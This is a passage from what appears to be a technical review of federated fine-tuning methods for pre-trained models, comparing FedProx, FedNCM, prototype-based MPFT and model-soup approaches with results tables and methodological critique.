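The proximal penalty can easily be applied in every round, as in FedProx. Like GNP, FedProx keeps the model close to the latest shared weights rather than the pre-trained ones. *Local Superior Soups* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared FedProx with FedAvg on four image datasets after one round and after three. FedProx did worse in all eight comparisons, for example by 2.3 points on DomainNet after three rounds. With so few rounds, penalizing movement away from the shared weights may mainly slow learning.

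FedProx gave a better result with longer training. In *Guiding The Last Layer in Federated Learning with Pre-Trained Models*, Legate, Bernier and colleagues (2023) found that it raised accuracy from 85.4% to 87.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.5% to 65.5% on photographs of flowers. These gains are still much smaller than those from proximal tuning of a finished model.

### Setting the head from class averages

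Legate and colleagues apply the idea behind LP-FT once, before federated fine-tuning begins, and give all clients the same head. Their method, FedNCM, takes one exchange between the clients and the server:

1. Each client runs its examples through the frozen pre-trained encoder and adds up the features for each class.
2. The server adds the clients' totals and divides by the number of examples in the class, which gives the class's average feature vector.
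3. The server scales each average to length one and uses it as that class's weights in the head.

FedNCM's result doesn't depend on how the examples are divided among clients. Suppose there is one feature, and its values sum to 72 over client A's 90 positive reviews and to 4 over client B's 10. The server computes (72 + 4)/(90 + 10) = 0.76, the same as with pooled data. Averaging the clients' averages, 0.8 and 0.4, would give 0.6. Because the server needs only sums, FedNCM also works with secure aggregation.

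Legate and colleagues tested this with SqueezeNet, a small image network, and 100 clients at α = 0.1. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | FedNCM alone | Federated linear probing | Full fine-tuning | FedNCM, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8 | 82.5 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Flowers-102 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 64.5 | 74.9 |
| CUB (bird species) | 37.9 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 55.0 |
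| Stanford Cars | 20.3 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 54.8 |
| EuroSAT (a subset) | 81.8 | 92.6 | 95.6 | 96.0 |

Starting from the better head improved full fine-tuning on every dataset and added almost no communication. On CIFAR-10, FedNCM sent about 4 MB in total, compared with 120 GB for the fine-tuning that followed. FedNCM's advantage also grew as clients' labels became more uneven, so a shared head seems to help where separate LP-FT by each client did not.

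The gain on Flowers-102 is weaker evidence of good fine-tuning than its size suggests. The dataset has only 1,020 training images for 100 clients, and full fine-tuning did worse than leaving the encoder unchanged. Fine-tuning the whole network after FedNCM added only 3.1 points and ended barely ahead of linear probing.

Theory also gives a reason to expect less feature distortion. Legate and colleagues use a result, based on the neural tangent kernel approximation, that a client's features move by at most a constant times the starting head's average prediction error. With three classes, a head that gives each a probability of one third has an error of 0.82, measured as the distance from the correct answer (1, 0, 0). A head that gives the correct class 80% and the others 10% each has an error of 0.24, so the limit is about 70% lower.

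The limit applies only when training changes the weights slightly. Even with a good head, accuracy on Stanford Cars and EuroSAT fell in the first few rounds of fine-tuning before recovering. Legate and colleagues link this drop to the learning rate and suggest starting with a lower one. Linear probing can also provide protection by making the head's weights larger, but FedNCM doesn't because it fixes each class's weights at length one.

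All the accuracies in the table are in-distribution (ID), and higher ID accuracy doesn't show that the encoder moved less. But FedNCM would be easy to add to the experiment by Du and colleagues, whose clients started with a random head. It also worked well when Legate and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of RoBERTa, to sort news articles by topic. RoBERTa's usual head has a hidden layer, so the server would have to replace it with a single linear layer before using FedNCM.

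Class averages also give common and rare classes equal weight, which would remove any initial bias towards "positive". Later rounds could bring the bias back, but the server could then repeat the calculation with the finished encoder to get a new head without collecting anyone's examples.

### Training one adapter on everyone's features

Another way to avoid client drift is to move the training to the server. *Enhancing Federated Domain Adaptation with Multi-Domain Prototype-Based Federated Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes MPFT, in which clients only compute features with a frozen CLIP image encoder. Each client then uploads labelled prototypes, which can be the average of its features for each class, the centres of clusters of similar examples, or the features of randomly chosen examples. The server trains one adapter on all the prototypes and sends it back, so the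 process takes one round.

In the main tests, each client had one image style. Every method used the same frozen encoder and trained only an adapter. The accuracy columns show percentages, and the costs are totals for DomainNet with 50 classes.

| Method | DomainNet, other clients' styles | DomainNet, own style | PACS, other clients' styles | PACS, own style | Data sent | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
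| Each client alone | 73.61 | 86.09 | 65.47 | 99.84 | 0 | 241 s |
| FedAvg | 79.02 | 73.45 | 97.25 | 98.87 | 144 MB | 1,934 s |
| MPFT, class averages | 80.77 | 78.13 | 94.86 | 97.03 | 3.6 MB | 2 s |
| MPFT, 30% of examples | 82.36 | 82.94 | 98.87 | 99.19 | 30.9 MB | 455 s |

With 30% of the examples, MPFT beat FedAvg in all four accuracy columns and used far fewer resources. Class averages used even fewer but scored lower than FedAvg on PACS, probably because one average can't represent the variety within a class.

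Scores in different columns are not comparable. The paper defines the "own" and "other" averages so that every style counts equally often in both, which means a single shared model should score the same on each. FedAvg's two scores on DomainNet differ by 5.6 points, so the evaluation must not have followed that definition exactly. Comparing scores within a column is safer.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues also made the clients more alike by mixing their data. When half of each client's images came from another style, FedAvg's accuracy on other clients' styles rose from 79.0% to 80.9%, while MPFT's fell from 82.4% to 81.4%. MPFT's lead shrank from 3.3 points to 0.5. This is fairly direct evidence that averaging adapters lowers accuracy when clients' inputs differ, and that training on shared features avoids much of that loss.

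The paper calls accuracy on other clients' styles "out-of-domain", but the server trained on features from every client's style. A test on a new source would have to leave one client's prototypes out of the server's training. The main results also don't include untuned CLIP for comparison.

The main added drawback is weaker privacy. With random sampling, clients upload the features of individual images, which reveal more than class totals summed across clients. Adding a little noise to class averages lowered accuracy on other clients' DomainNet styles by only 0.1 points, and a simulated attacker failed to reconstruct an image from its features after a million steps. Zhang, Duan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might still be able to determine whether a particular example was in the training data.

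### Averaging several models on each client

Clients can also average several models into one, called a model soup, before uploading it. *FedSoup* (2023) builds each client's soup from shared models that the server sent in earlier rounds. The client averages those that do well on its own validation data, then interpolates between this average and its local model during training. Reusing old models avoids training extra ones, but the client has to evaluate the candidates. It also can't tell from its own validation data which old model works best on other data.

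Local Superior Soups trains new models instead. A client starts a pool with the current shared model $\theta_t$ and adds others one at a time, each starting from the average of the pool. At every training step, it draws random mixing proportions, computes the loss of the mixed model $\theta_{\text{mix}}$, and updates only the newest model $\theta$. It minimizes

$$F_k(\theta_{\text{mix}}) + c_1\|\theta-\theta_t\| - c_2\,\bar d(\theta),$$

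where $\bar d(\theta)$ is the average distance from $\theta$ to the models in the pool. The term with $c_1$ keeps the new model near the shared one, and the term with $c_2$ pushes it away from the rest of the pool. The client finally uploads the average of the pool.

Training on random mixtures is meant to produce a wide region of weights with low loss. If the clients' regions overlap, the server's average is more likely to fall in the overlap. Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested this with five clients, either dividing the data by label at α = 1 or giving clients images from different sources. The table shows the shared model's accuracy in per cent after three rounds. SWA averages the weights that a client passes through during ordinary training.

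| Dataset | How clients differ | FedAvg | SWA | Local Superior Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Labels | 90.04 | 91.03 | 92.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels | 66.74 | 67.45 | 75.16 |
| Digit5 | Source of the digits | 80.48 | 85.33 | 92.97 |
| DomainNet | Image style | 29.43 | 35.90 | 41.35 |

The comparison with FedAvg is uneven because FedAvg's clients took 8 steps per round, while the soup method trained four models for 8 steps each and needed four times the memory. SWA is a better baseline because its clients also took extra steps. It achieved about half of the soup method's gain on DomainNet but less than a tenth on CIFAR-10, so longer local training doesn't explain the whole advantage.

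Three rounds are also very few for FedAvg, which took hundreds to reach an accuracy that the soup method nearly matched in six to eight. Much of the benefit is therefore speed, although Chen, Jiang and colleagues also report higher final accuracy. They found that averaging more models raised the lowest accuracy on other clients' data.

The method did much less to preserve accuracy when clients adapted a finished model. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, it scored 45.34% on other clients' DomainNet images, only 3 points higher than full fine-tuning and 12 points lower than LP-FT. It is designed to produce client models that average well, but in those experiments the server did no averaging after the clients tuned their copies.
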